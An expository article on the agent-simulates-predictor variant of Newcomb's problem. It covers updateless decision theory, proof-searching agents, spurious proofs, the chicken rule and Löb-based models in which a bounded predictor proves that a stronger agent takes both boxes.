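# The agent-simulates-predictor problem and what a bounded predictor can prove about a proof-based agent

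## What is the agent-simulates-predictor problem?

The agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP) is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. In ASP, the predictor has far less computing power than the agent. It predicts the agent's choice by reasoning in general terms about how the agent decides. The agent can compute everything the predictor does, including the prediction, and this extra power seems to make the agent lose out on the million dollars.

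### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The large one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small one. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes a predictor that has done this thousands of times and has never been wrong.

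Write A=1 if the agent takes one box and A=2 if it takes both. Write Ω=1 if the predictor fills the large box and Ω=2 if it leaves it empty. (The letters also serve as names for the two programs, agent A and predictor Ω.) The payoff U is $1,000,000 if Ω=1, plus $1,000 if A=2, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Ω=1, large box full | Ω=2, large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A=1, one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
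| A=2, both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick saw an argument for each choice, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates both. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen it and left the large box empty. With a predictor that is right 80% of the time, taking one box yields $800,000 on average and taking both yields $201,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The second argument is that the predictor has already acted, so if the large box contains x, the agent gets x by taking one box and x + $1,000 by taking both, whatever x is. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it, recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory, which counts only what the act brings about, recommends taking both. For the theories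 to disagree, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) requires that the agent have ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) also takes one box, but for a different reason. Wei Dai proposed it in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to imagine being a decision program S that must choose its own output. If S returns Y instead of Z, every program that calls S receives Y, and any routine logically equivalent to S also returns Y, wherever it runs. S should therefore return the output with the best consequences across all these programs. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the predictor contains such a routine, either a copy of the agent or something that gives the same answer, so Ω=A as a matter of logic. Then A=1 yields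 $1,000,000 and A=2 yields $1,000, so UDT takes one box. This requires no backward causation, because what the program returns determines both the prediction and the agent's choice.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent chooses without first revising its probabilities in light of what it sees. Dai's example is the counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100; on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that starts with $100 can expect to end up with $5,050 if it would pay on heads and $100 if it would not, so UDT pays even after seeing heads. No agent can know all the logical consequences of its output, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply beliefs about them. He left the design of this subroutine open, and ASP is a problem for this part of the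 theory.

### Drescher's version

The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed ASP in April 2010, in a discussion among members of a small decision theory mailing list. He distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar difficulty, which Wei Dai and others had already discussed. Vladimir Slepnev brought it to a wider audience in May 2011 by posting Drescher's statement on the forum LessWrong, together with a formal model of his own.

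Drescher's agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor relies on a high-level understanding of which decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power it has, rather than simulating the agent in detail. If each simulated the other step by step, neither would finish. The agent can finish its simulation here because the predictor's reasoning about it is a short, abstract argument.

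Suppose the agent deduces the predictor's output, either Ω=1 or Ω=2. It then gives that output probability 1, and the probability stays at 1 whether the agent assumes A=1 or A=2, provided it has not ruled out the action it assumes. The agent therefore does not regard the prediction as contingent on its choice, and only the $1,000 is left to decide. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the large box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both.

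From the fact that the agent runs UDT and will simulate it, the predictor can also deduce that the agent will take both boxes (A=2). It can do this without first knowing its own prediction, because the agent reaches the same conclusion whichever prediction the simulation returns. The predictor therefore leaves the large box empty, the agent's simulation returns Ω=2, and the agent gets $1,000. The prediction and the simulation were both correct, yet an agent with a different decision theory would have received $1,000,000 if it took only one box here and the predictor could tell that it would.

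Updatelessness does not lead the agent to take one box here, although it does lead the agent to pay in the counterfactual mugging after seeing the coin. That coin could have come up tails, and UDT gives weight to that case. Here the prediction is the output of a fixed program, so once the agent has calculated it, the agent's beliefs contain no other case to weigh.

In effect the agent is playing Newcomb's problem with a glass box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses that variant in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, which guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a million. If his verdict also applies to ASP, the agent made no mistake and was unlucky in its predictor. Drescher's complaint assumes that a good decision theory should do better.

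The predictor is also unusual because it gets the answer right without containing a copy of the agent. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), doubts that anyone could predict a person this way. He thinks a predictor that reliably foresees whether you will take one box must hold a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. You might then be the copy, in which case your decision affects the large box by ordinary causation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) applies this idea to causal decision theory. An agent that gives probability 0.5 to being the simulation compares 0.5 × $1,000,000 with 0.5 × $1,000 and finds one box better by $499,500. This reasoning fails with Drescher's predictor, which runs no copy that the agent could turn out to be. Aaronson is discussing human choosers, and a program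 with readable source code may be much easier to reason about without simulating it.

The better predictor also does worse in a bargaining game that *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human has only a vague idea of how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well. So the human writes 9, expecting the UDT agent to predict this and write 1. The UDT agent does so and earns $1, while the human earns $9.

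### Three kinds of weak predictor

A shortage of computing power does not determine how the predictor reaches its answer, and different versions of the problem fill this in differently.

The predictor's simplest method is to run the agent's program for a limited number of steps, N. If the agent has not finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes. If N is one million, an agent that returns A=1 after 500 steps gets $1,000,000. An agent that returns A=1 after two million steps gets nothing, because the predictor assumed it would take both boxes and the agent left the small box behind. This is the limited predictor problem, in which the agent must finish within N steps to get the $1,000,000.

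A predictor closer to Drescher's reads the agent's source code and searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that A=1 or that A=2. If it finds neither proof, it leaves the large box empty. Such a predictor can be much weaker than the agent and still be right, because a proof about a program can be far shorter than the program's run. For example, no computer will ever finish running a program that counts down from 10^100 to zero and then returns 1, but a few lines are enough to prove that every such countdown ends and that the program then returns 1.

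Other predictors learn from behaviour. If an agent has taken one box in fifty consecutive rounds, such a predictor will expect it to do the same in the next. The agent's current choice therefore helps cause later predictions, so in a long series even a causal decision theorist has a reason to take one box. A predictor that has never encountered the agent can also learn from smaller problems of the same form that it has the resources to solve. Any proposed remedy has to take account of how the predictor works, because a record of one-boxing has no effect on a predictor that looks only at source code.

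### Proofs and formal systems

A proof-searching predictor looks for proofs in a formal system, which consists of a language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. Every line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a program can check the proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the successor of a number (the next one up), addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. One can prove 2+2=4 in PA by twice applying the axiom that x plus the successor of y equals the successor of x+y, and then applying the axiom that x+0=x.

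PA can prove statements about programs as well as about numbers. Logicians can code programs and the records of their runs as numbers, which turns "program A returns 1" into a statement of arithmetic. If A does halt and return 1, PA can prove it, because the record of the whole run can be turned into a proof.

That proof may be very long. The longer a proof is, measured in symbols, the harder it is to find, because an exhaustive search tries every string of symbols in turn. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about ten trillion strings of length 10, and each extra symbol multiplies the number by 20. A predictor with just enough computing time to search all proofs of some length therefore cannot find one that is even modestly longer. The agent in ASP has much more computing time, enough to find a proof that consists of the complete record of the predictor's search.

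A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent system is useless for prediction because every statement follows from a contradiction. For example, PA with the added axiom 0=1 proves both A=1 and A=2 about any agent. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems are unsound. PA is consistent, so by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a system that is consistent but unsound.

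ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is a much stronger system than PA, and most mathematicians regard it as the foundation of their subject. It proves everything about numbers that PA proves. It also proves that PA is sound, and hence consistent, which PA itself cannot do. So someone reasoning in ZFC who learns that PA proves A=1 can conclude that A=1, while someone reasoning in PA cannot in general make that inference.

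In ASP, the predictor can have stronger axioms even though the agent has more computing power. For example, the predictor might search only ZFC proofs of moderate length, while the agent searches PA proofs long enough to contain every step of the predictor's work. The predictor can then prove general facts about the agent's formal system that the agent's own axioms cannot prove. A commenter on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a forum post that builds such a model, points out that the agent's formal system does not prove that the predictor's formal system is consistent. The commenter adds that one could argue an agent in this position is right to take both boxes.

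## How does an agent decide by searching for proofs?

Drescher's statement of ASP does not specify how the agent deduces anything, and Dai did not specify the corresponding part of updateless decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a search for proofs for this part in the 2010 forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His model consists of two deterministic programs. The world program takes no input, calls the agent's program one or more times, and returns the payoff U. The agent's program returns a number A that stands for an action. The agent has the source code of both programs, so the outcome follows from information it already has.

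The agent goes through all proofs of at most L symbols in a formal system such as PA. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "if A=a then U=u", the agent adds the action a and the payoff u to a list. After the search, it returns the action with the highest payoff on the list.

The "could" in Slepnev's title refers to an old puzzle about choice. A deterministic program has only one possible output, so it is unclear in what sense it could have returned another. In this model, an action is an option if the agent can derive consequences from assuming that it takes that action. The assumption is false for every action except the one the agent actually takes.

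### Newcomb's problem as a search for proofs

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor simply calls the agent's program, so Ω=A. The world program puts $1,000,000 in the large box unless A=2. It then returns the contents of the large box, plus $1,000 if A=2. Two implications follow:

- If A=1 then U=$1,000,000. Assume A=1. The predictor's call returns 1, so the large box is full. The agent's own choice is also 1, so the small box adds nothing.
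- If A=2 then U=$1,000. Assume A=2. The predictor's call returns 2, so the large box is empty, and the small box adds $1,000.

Each proof takes a few lines and relies only on the world program. The agent can treat its own code, including the proof search, as a black box. It puts both payoffs on its list, returns A=1 and gets $1,000,000.

This conclusion holds only if the list contains no higher payoff. Suppose the agent also found a proof of "if A=2 then U=$5,000,000". It would return 2, and the world program would pay $1,000. PA can verify any finished run of a program, so it would prove A=2 and U=$1,000. But A=2 and the implication would also let PA prove U=$5,000,000, a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the agent therefore always gets the highest payoff on its list, because it takes the action that the corresponding implication assumes.

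Proofs let the agent handle worlds that contain it under another name. A reply on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives this reason in response to a comment about why the agent doesn't just replace every call to A in the world program with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. Suppose the predictor runs a program B, which is written differently from A but always returns the same answer. Replacing the calls to A changes the agent's choice but not B's output, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. A proof search can first establish that B=A and then derive the same two implications as before.

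### Spurious proofs

The agent takes one box (A=1), so "if A=2 then U=$1,000" has a false antecedent. In logic, an implication with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent is. "If A=2 then U=u" is therefore true for every u, and its truth gives no information about what taking both boxes is worth.

They can also be provable. If a system proves A≠2, then assuming A=2 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff can be derived. A proof is spurious if it establishes "if A=a then U=u" only because A does not equal a. Every step in such a proof is valid, but the payoff it gives is no help in choosing an action.

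Slepnev's first agent has some protection against such proofs, because it finishes its search before it chooses. Suppose PA had a proof of A≠2 short enough for the agent to extend, within the length limit L, to a proof of "if A=2 then U=$1,000,000,000". The agent would then take both boxes, so A≠2 would be false even though PA had proved it. But an agent that searches without a length limit can't finish its search before choosing. If it uses the first payoff it can prove for each action, it may find a spurious proof before the genuine one.

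*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 (written A=5) or $10 (A=10). The world program pays out whichever amount the agent takes. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any program will ever stop. To find out whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches for one and stops only if it finds it. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that the action yields that payoff.

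Suppose the agent tries a payoff of $5 first for A=5, but tries $0 before $10 for A=10. Then the following argument goes through:

1. Assume that PA proves A≠10.
2. PA then also proves "if A=10 then U=$0", because the antecedent contradicts what it has proved.
3. The agent tries $0 first for this action, so it keeps $0 as the payoff of taking the $10. For the other action it keeps $5, which follows from the world program.
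4. The agent therefore takes the $5, so A≠10.

PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if PA proves A≠10, then A≠10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves any statement for which it can prove such an implication. PA therefore proves A≠10, and the agent takes the $5.

PA proved nothing false here. The agent relied on the statement "if A=10 then U=$0", which is true because the agent took the $5 and so made the antecedent false. If the agent had tried $10 before $0, it would have found the real payoff and taken the $10. The agent knows its own search order, and the step in PA from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on it" depends on that fact.

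Restricting the agent to true information would not help. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a world that pays $1,000 for A=1 and $5 for A=2, and an agent that relies on a subroutine for the probabilities of logical statements. The subroutine assigns 99% probability to "if A=1 then U=$1" and to "if A=2 then U=$5". The agent therefore picks A=2, which makes both statements true. The bad advice about A=1 is never tested, because the agent does not take that action. Explaining what is wrong with the advice requires an account of logical counterfactuals that goes beyond true implications.

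### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, found a way to block spurious proofs. Before it compares payoffs, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Slepnev published an agent with this rule in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. With a formal system S, such as PA, and a halting oracle, the agent proceeds as follows:

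1. If S proves A≠a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A=a then U=u". If some action has no such payoff, stop without an answer.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing "chicken with the universe". The agent uses its halting oracle only to check whether certain proof searches halt. Those searches do not consult the oracle, even though they look for proofs about an agent that does. The agent therefore avoids the problem one commenter raised, that a halting oracle cannot answer questions about programs that consult it.

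In Newcomb's problem, S proves the same two implications as before from the world program alone. Suppose it also proved "if A=1 then U=$42". Since it also proves "if A=1 then U=$1,000,000", and U cannot have two values, it would prove A≠1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, so S would have proved something false. Therefore, if S is sound, each action has exactly one provable payoff. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

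The rule works by making the agent's choice unprovable in S. With two actions, a proof of A=1 gives a proof of A≠2. The agent first checks for a proof of A≠2 and returns 2 if there is one. So if S proves A≠2, it also proves that this proof exists and that the agent's code returns 2. S then proves both A≠2 and A=2, which makes it inconsistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove A=1, even though the agent returns 1.

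Consistency alone does not rule out a proof of A=2, which would also prove A≠1. If S is consistent and proves A≠1, the agent's first check finds no proof of A≠2, its second check finds the proof of A≠1, and it returns 1. S has then proved a falsehood, so it is unsound. It can still be consistent, because it may be unable to prove A=1. To prove A=1, S would have to prove that it has no proof of A≠2. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, this would amount to proving its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot do by Gödel's second theorem.

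Slepnev originally wrote that S would be inconsistent in such a case, but changed this to "unsound" after readers pointed out the gap. A later comment shows that a weaker assumption than soundness is enough, namely that S remains consistent when one adds the axiom "S is consistent".

Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent but unsound system that fails this condition. The system proves that it is inconsistent and hence that it proves A≠2. From the agent's code, it then proves that step 1 returns 2, so it proves A=2 and therefore A≠1. But the system has no proof of A≠2, so the agent's first check finds nothing. The second check finds the proof of A≠1, and the agent returns 1. An agent using this system always takes the action it checks second, whatever the payoffs. Here it gets the million, but with the checks in the opposite order it would take both boxes and get $1,000.

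PA itself does not cause this problem, because it is sound. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so someone who reasons in ZFC can prove that an agent using PA takes one box. The chicken rule prevents only the agent's own system and weaker ones from proving what the agent will choose.

Under the chicken rule, the agent deliberately prevents its own formal system from predicting it. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory and notes that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. He also proves that simple agents like the one in the $5 and $10 example have no real alternative. If one knows only the actions and the possible payoffs, only one search strategy guarantees the best result. For every action, the agent must start its search at a payoff at least as high as any it could actually receive. If PA then proved A≠a, the agent would conclude that a yields this payoff and take a, much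 as it would under the chicken rule.

### Replacing the oracle with a bounded search

No computer can contain a halting oracle. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, agents with time limits came first, and the oracle was mainly a way to remove the arbitrary limit. An agent that could in principle run on a computer replaces each question to the oracle with a search through all proofs up to some length, so it always finishes.

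This lets PA prove the agent's choice, A=1, from the record of the finished run. That proof contains every step of the agent's search, so it is much longer than any proof the agent examined. The chicken rule now guarantees only that PA has no proof of the agent's choice short enough for the agent to find in step 1.

The two searches also need different limits. Suppose step 2 examines proofs of up to L symbols, and the genuine proof of "if A=1 then U=$1,000,000" has k symbols. A spurious proof of "if A=1 then U=$42" could have as many as L symbols. Combining the two gives a proof of A≠1 with slightly more than L+k symbols. Step 1 has to search at least that far, or it may miss this proof and step 2 could then find the spurious one.

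In return, the bounded agent needs a weaker assumption about its formal system, namely that PA is consistent. If step 1 finds a proof of A≠a, the agent returns a, and PA can prove A=a from the record of the run, including any earlier checks that found nothing, because each check covered only finitely many proofs. PA would then prove both A=a and A≠a. So if PA is consistent, step 1 never finds a proof of A≠a for any action a, including those the agent checks later.

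The limit is still arbitrary, as Slepnev points out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, because the world program does not determine it. Suppose that for A=1 the world program calculates for a trillion steps before it pays out the million, and that there is no shorter way to prove the result. An agent that examines proofs of up to a million symbols will not find the implication for A=1. Slepnev's first agent would have only the $1,000 for A=2 on its list and would take both boxes. The later agent would stop without an answer, because it could not prove a payoff for one of its actions.

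### The chicken rule does not hide the prediction

Proof search works well when the payoff depends only on the agent's action and short proofs connect the two. One comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls such problems "fair" and says there is no good account of even slightly "unfair" ones, such as ASP. ASP has the same payoffs as the ordinary Newcomb's problem but differs in what the agent can prove about the predictor.

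In the ordinary problem, the predictor calls the agent's program, and the agent's formal system proves Ω=A in a line or two. A proof of Ω=1 would immediately give a proof of A=1, and likewise for Ω=2 and A=2. The chicken rule prevents the system from proving which action the agent takes, so it also prevents the system from proving the prediction.

In ASP, the predictor is a separate program, and the agent searches far enough to find a proof of whichever is true, Ω=1 or Ω=2. This does not trigger the chicken rule, which responds only to proofs of A≠a. To derive A≠1 from Ω=2, the agent's formal system would have to prove that the prediction is correct, which it may be unable to do. The chicken rule protects the agent because the agent can refute a proof of A≠1 by taking one box. A similar rule for predictions could not protect it in the same way, because Ω is the output of another program and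 no choice the agent makes can refute a proof of Ω=2.

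## Why does the more powerful agent leave with only $1,000?

An agent with a long enough proof search finds a proof of Ω=1 or of Ω=2, and the chicken rule does not stop it from using that proof. Drescher argued informally that such an agent takes both boxes and that a much weaker predictor can foresee this. In May 2011, Slepnev published Drescher's statement along with a model that turns the argument into a derivation about two proof searches.

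### Slepnev's model

The agent searches all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. It has no chicken rule. The predictor searches all proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, for a proof of A=1 or of A=2, and fills the large box or leaves it empty accordingly. The predictor's one advantage is an extra axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent. For example, the agent might use PA and the predictor PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

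M must be large enough for a proof that contains the whole record of the predictor's search. Even if N were only 10 and the alphabet had 20 symbols, writing down all the strings in that search would take about a hundred trillion symbols. The agent examines every proof up to at least that length. The predictor could never run such a search, but it can reason about it from the agent's source code.

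Let X be the amount in the large box, either $1,000,000 or $0. The predictor can then prove the following:

1. The predictor's own search comes to an end, and a record of it fits within M symbols. The agent therefore finds a proof that the large box contains X, whichever amount that is.
2. With a few more lines, the agent also proves "if A=1 then U=X" and "if A=2 then U=X+$1,000".
3. Suppose that A=1. The agent takes the action with the highest proven payoff, so it must also have found a proof of "if A=1 then U=Y", where Y is at least X+$1,000.
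4. U cannot equal both X and Y, so PA proves A≠1. But PA also proves A=1, from the record of the agent's finished run. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The extra axiom states that PA is consistent. The supposition A=1 is therefore false, and A=2.

None of these steps depends on the value of X, so the argument is not circular even though it mentions the predictor's output. It is also short, because it describes two long searches without carrying them out. If N is large enough to allow this proof, the predictor proves A=2 and leaves the large box empty. The agent then finds that taking one box yields $0 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes both.

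Step 4 relies on the same fact as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, that proofs of two different payoffs for the same action yield a proof that the agent does not take that action. This helps the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem by ruling out spurious payoffs, but in ASP it guarantees that no other payoffs replace X and X+$1,000, so taking both boxes always looks better.

The agent would take both boxes even if the large box were full, but then the predictor would have been wrong. The only correct prediction about this agent is Ω=2, so no accurate predictor could put the million in the large box.

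A reader of Slepnev's post objected that the problem does not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof. This does not affect the result here, because the predictor finds a proof. If the predictor lacked the extra axiom and left the box empty by default, the agent would still get $1,000, but the predictor would have been right without proving anything.

Another reader asked what would happen if the agent proved in advance that relying on any proof longer than N symbols leaves it with only $1,000. According to one reply, the agent can prove this, but its program has no step that uses the result. The program collects payoffs and chooses the action with the highest one. An agent could find the long proof and still succeed if it then ignored it. Slepnev wrote that he wanted a decision theory that would do this when the situation called for it, and that his own formalization did not.

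### A lemma about what the stronger axioms can prove

In Slepnev's model, the agent has the longer search and the predictor has the stronger axioms. In 2015, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire compared two cases, with the agent and the predictor swapping these advantages from one case to the other. In both, one program uses ZFC but examines only proofs up to some length, while the other uses the weaker axioms of PA but searches without a limit.

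LaVictoire's analysis rests on a lemma. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that A finishes within T steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

**A=1 if and only if PA proves A=1.**

The proof has two halves:

- *If PA proves A=1, then A=1.* ZFC proves that PA is sound, and this is a special case.
- *If A=1, then PA proves A=1.* A finishes within T steps, and the record of any finished run can be turned into a PA proof of its result. ZFC proves this as a general fact about programs and then applies it to A.

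The PA proof in the second half may be extremely long, but ZFC has to prove only that it exists. The ZFC proof must mention the number T but doesn't go through T steps, and LaVictoire puts its length at roughly the logarithm of T. A trillion, for example, takes only thirteen digits to write. The same reasoning works for A=2, and for the predictor's program Ω if Ω is the one with a limited search.

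By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the first half of the lemma only when it already proves A=1. The program that uses ZFC can therefore treat the other program's theorems as true before computing them, but the program that uses PA cannot do the same with the ZFC program's theorems.

Each of LaVictoire's agents first searches for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof, or takes both boxes if it finds none. Starting with the highest possible payoff makes a separate chicken rule unnecessary, as one would expect from Benson-Tilsen's result about search order.

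Like Slepnev's first agent, an agent of this kind always receives the payoff it acted on, if its formal system is sound. This is enough to work out both cases.

### Case 1: the agent trusts the predictor

In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to L symbols, and the predictor searches PA proofs without a limit. The predictor stops when it finds a proof of A=1 or A=2, then fills or empties the large box to match. It always finds one, because the agent's search is finite and PA can prove the result of any finished run. Since PA is sound, the prediction is always correct.

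The agent can prove this too. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that A=1 if and only if PA proves A=1. ZFC also proves that PA is consistent, so the predictor cannot find a proof of the wrong answer first. Therefore, Ω=1 if and only if A=1. The agent's running time is enormous, but an expression such as 20^L gives its approximate size in a few symbols, so all of this fits within L symbols if L is large enough.

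The agent's search then goes as follows:

1. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it acted on such a proof, it would receive that amount, which requires a full large box and A=2. The prediction would then be wrong, which is impossible, so the agent finds no such proof.
2. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000. It finds one for A=1, because A=1 implies Ω=1. It cannot act on a proof for A=2, because taking both boxes never pays exactly $1,000,000.

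The agent takes one box. PA proves this from the record of the run, the predictor finds the proof, and the agent gets $1,000,000. (LaVictoire assumes only that ZFC is consistent. This is enough because both programs finish, so ZFC would prove their actual results and contradict any false payoff the agent had acted on.)

This does not solve ASP, because the predictor now has the greater search power. It could run the agent's program, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The agent cannot run the predictor's search to completion, but it can prove that the search will end in a correct prediction, so it takes one box.

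### Case 2: the agent simulates the predictor

In the second case, the predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to L symbols and the agent searches PA proofs without a limit. An unlimited search for a proof that does not exist never ends, so the agent needs a halting oracle to know when to move on to the next payoff.

The predictor's search is finite, so the lemma applies to Ω. ZFC therefore proves that PA proves whichever is true, Ω=1 or Ω=2. The predictor can then reason about both possibilities:

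- Suppose Ω=1. PA proves this, and so it also proves "if A=2 then U=$1,001,000". The agent's search for $1,001,000 therefore succeeds. Since PA is sound, the agent receives the payoff it acts on, and only taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. So A=2.
- Suppose Ω=2. The large box is empty, so U is either $0 or $1,000. The agent cannot act on a proof of a higher payoff, because it would have to receive that payoff. PA proves Ω=2, and so it also proves "if A=2 then U=$1,000". The agent's search for $1,000 succeeds, and with an empty large box only taking both boxes pays that amount. So A=2.

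The agent takes both boxes in either case. The argument for this is short in ZFC, so the predictor finds a proof of A=2 and leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Slepnev commented that this case was very similar to his own model of 2011. LaVictoire agreed and could not explain how he had skipped the second half of the post from which he had quoted Drescher. He had thus arrived at the same result with a different agent. Here are the three models side by side:

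| Model | Agent's axioms | Agent's search | Predictor's axioms | Predictor's search | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev's model | PA | up to M symbols | PA plus "PA is consistent" | up to N symbols, far fewer than M | both boxes | $1,000 |
| Case 1 | ZFC | up to L symbols | PA | unlimited | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | PA | unlimited | ZFC | up to L symbols | both boxes | $1,000 |

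The agent that gets the million has stronger axioms as well as a shorter search, so we can't tell from the table alone which difference matters. But the argument in Case 2 that the agent takes both boxes uses only two facts about the agent's formal system, that it is sound and that it proves the value of Ω.

If the agent in Case 2 used ZFC instead of PA and kept its unlimited search, it would still take both boxes, provided ZFC is sound. The predictor could no longer rely on the lemma, because ZFC does not prove its own soundness, and might therefore find no proof about the agent. In that case it would leave the large box empty by default, and the agent would again get $1,000, because stronger axioms do not help an agent that still calculates the prediction and acts on it.

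### The same results without finite limits

The problem can also arise without the arbitrary limits M, N and L. LaVictoire described a version without them, based on an idea by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It uses Π1 statements, which claim that every whole number has some property that a program can check for any given number. "PA is consistent" is one, because it claims that no number codes a PA proof of a contradiction. "This program never halts" is another. Adding every true Π1 statement to PA as an axiom gives a system called PA+Π1. No ordinary program can list its axioms, but one can think of it as PA with access to a halting oracle.

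One side now uses ZFC and has a halting oracle, which tells it whether ZFC proves a given statement. The other side again has weaker axioms but greater search power. It uses PA+Π1 and needs a second-level oracle, which tells it whether programs that consult a halting oracle will halt.

The lemma carries over to any statement built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not". ZFC proves that such a statement is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves it:

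- ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, so whatever PA+Π1 proves is true.
- A true Π1 statement is an axiom of PA+Π1. If a Π1 statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by checking that number. PA+Π1 therefore settles every Π1 statement correctly, and with it every combination of them.

The output of a program that consults the ZFC oracle depends on which statements ZFC proves. "ZFC does not prove this statement" is a Π1 statement, because it claims that no number codes such a proof. The lemma therefore covers the program's output, and the proofs of the two cases still work. An agent with ZFC takes one box when the predictor uses PA+Π1, and an agent with PA+Π1 takes both when the predictor uses ZFC. The agent still loses the million when its search can settle what the predictor will do, so finite limits are not the cause.

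### Why the agent cannot compute the prediction and also trust it

An agent that could both calculate the prediction and prove it correct could see that taking one box goes with a full large box. The agent in Case 1 can only prove the prediction correct, and the agent in Case 2 can only calculate it. No agent of the kinds described so far can do both if its formal system is sound.

Let S be the agent's formal system, and suppose that the agent's search finds proofs of both Ω=A and Ω=1. Together they give A=1, and hence A≠2. Once S proves A≠2, it proves "if A=2 then U=u" for every payoff u, and each type of agent then takes both boxes:

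- The agent in Slepnev's 2011 model finds an enormous payoff for A=2 and takes that action.
- An agent with the chicken rule takes both boxes because it has proved that it will not.
- LaVictoire's agent finds a proof that A=2 yields $1,001,000 and stops there.

S has therefore proved A=1 about an agent that returns 2. If the prediction were Ω=2, S would prove A≠1 and the agent would take one box for the same reasons. S proves something false either way, so it is unsound. This assumes the search is long enough to include the few extra lines needed to derive the spurious payoff from the two proofs.

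Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, concludes from this difficulty that an agent might want to make its decision unpredictable to itself. In ASP, this means an agent that can calculate the prediction must be unable to prove, within its search, that the prediction matches its choice.

In Slepnev's model, the agent can carry out the predictor's argument in PA through step 4 and prove that A=2 if PA is consistent. Step 5 requires the consistency of PA, which Gödel's second theorem prevents PA from proving. The agent calculates that the predictor has proved A=2, but it lacks the predictor's axiom that PA is consistent, so it cannot use that proof.

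One reader suggested that the predictor's extra axiom could be called an unfair advantage, because the agent cannot have a matching one. If the agent's system also had an axiom stating that the predictor's system is consistent, both systems would be inconsistent. To see why, call the agent's system S and the predictor's system T, and suppose that each has an axiom stating that the other is consistent. S can then reason as follows:

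1. Suppose S is inconsistent. Then there is a proof of a contradiction in S.
2. T can check that proof, so T proves that S is inconsistent.
3. T also has the axiom that S is consistent, so T is inconsistent.
4. This contradicts the axiom in S that T is consistent. So S is consistent.

S has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. The same argument applies to T. So at most one of the two programs can have such an axiom about the other, unless both systems are inconsistent.

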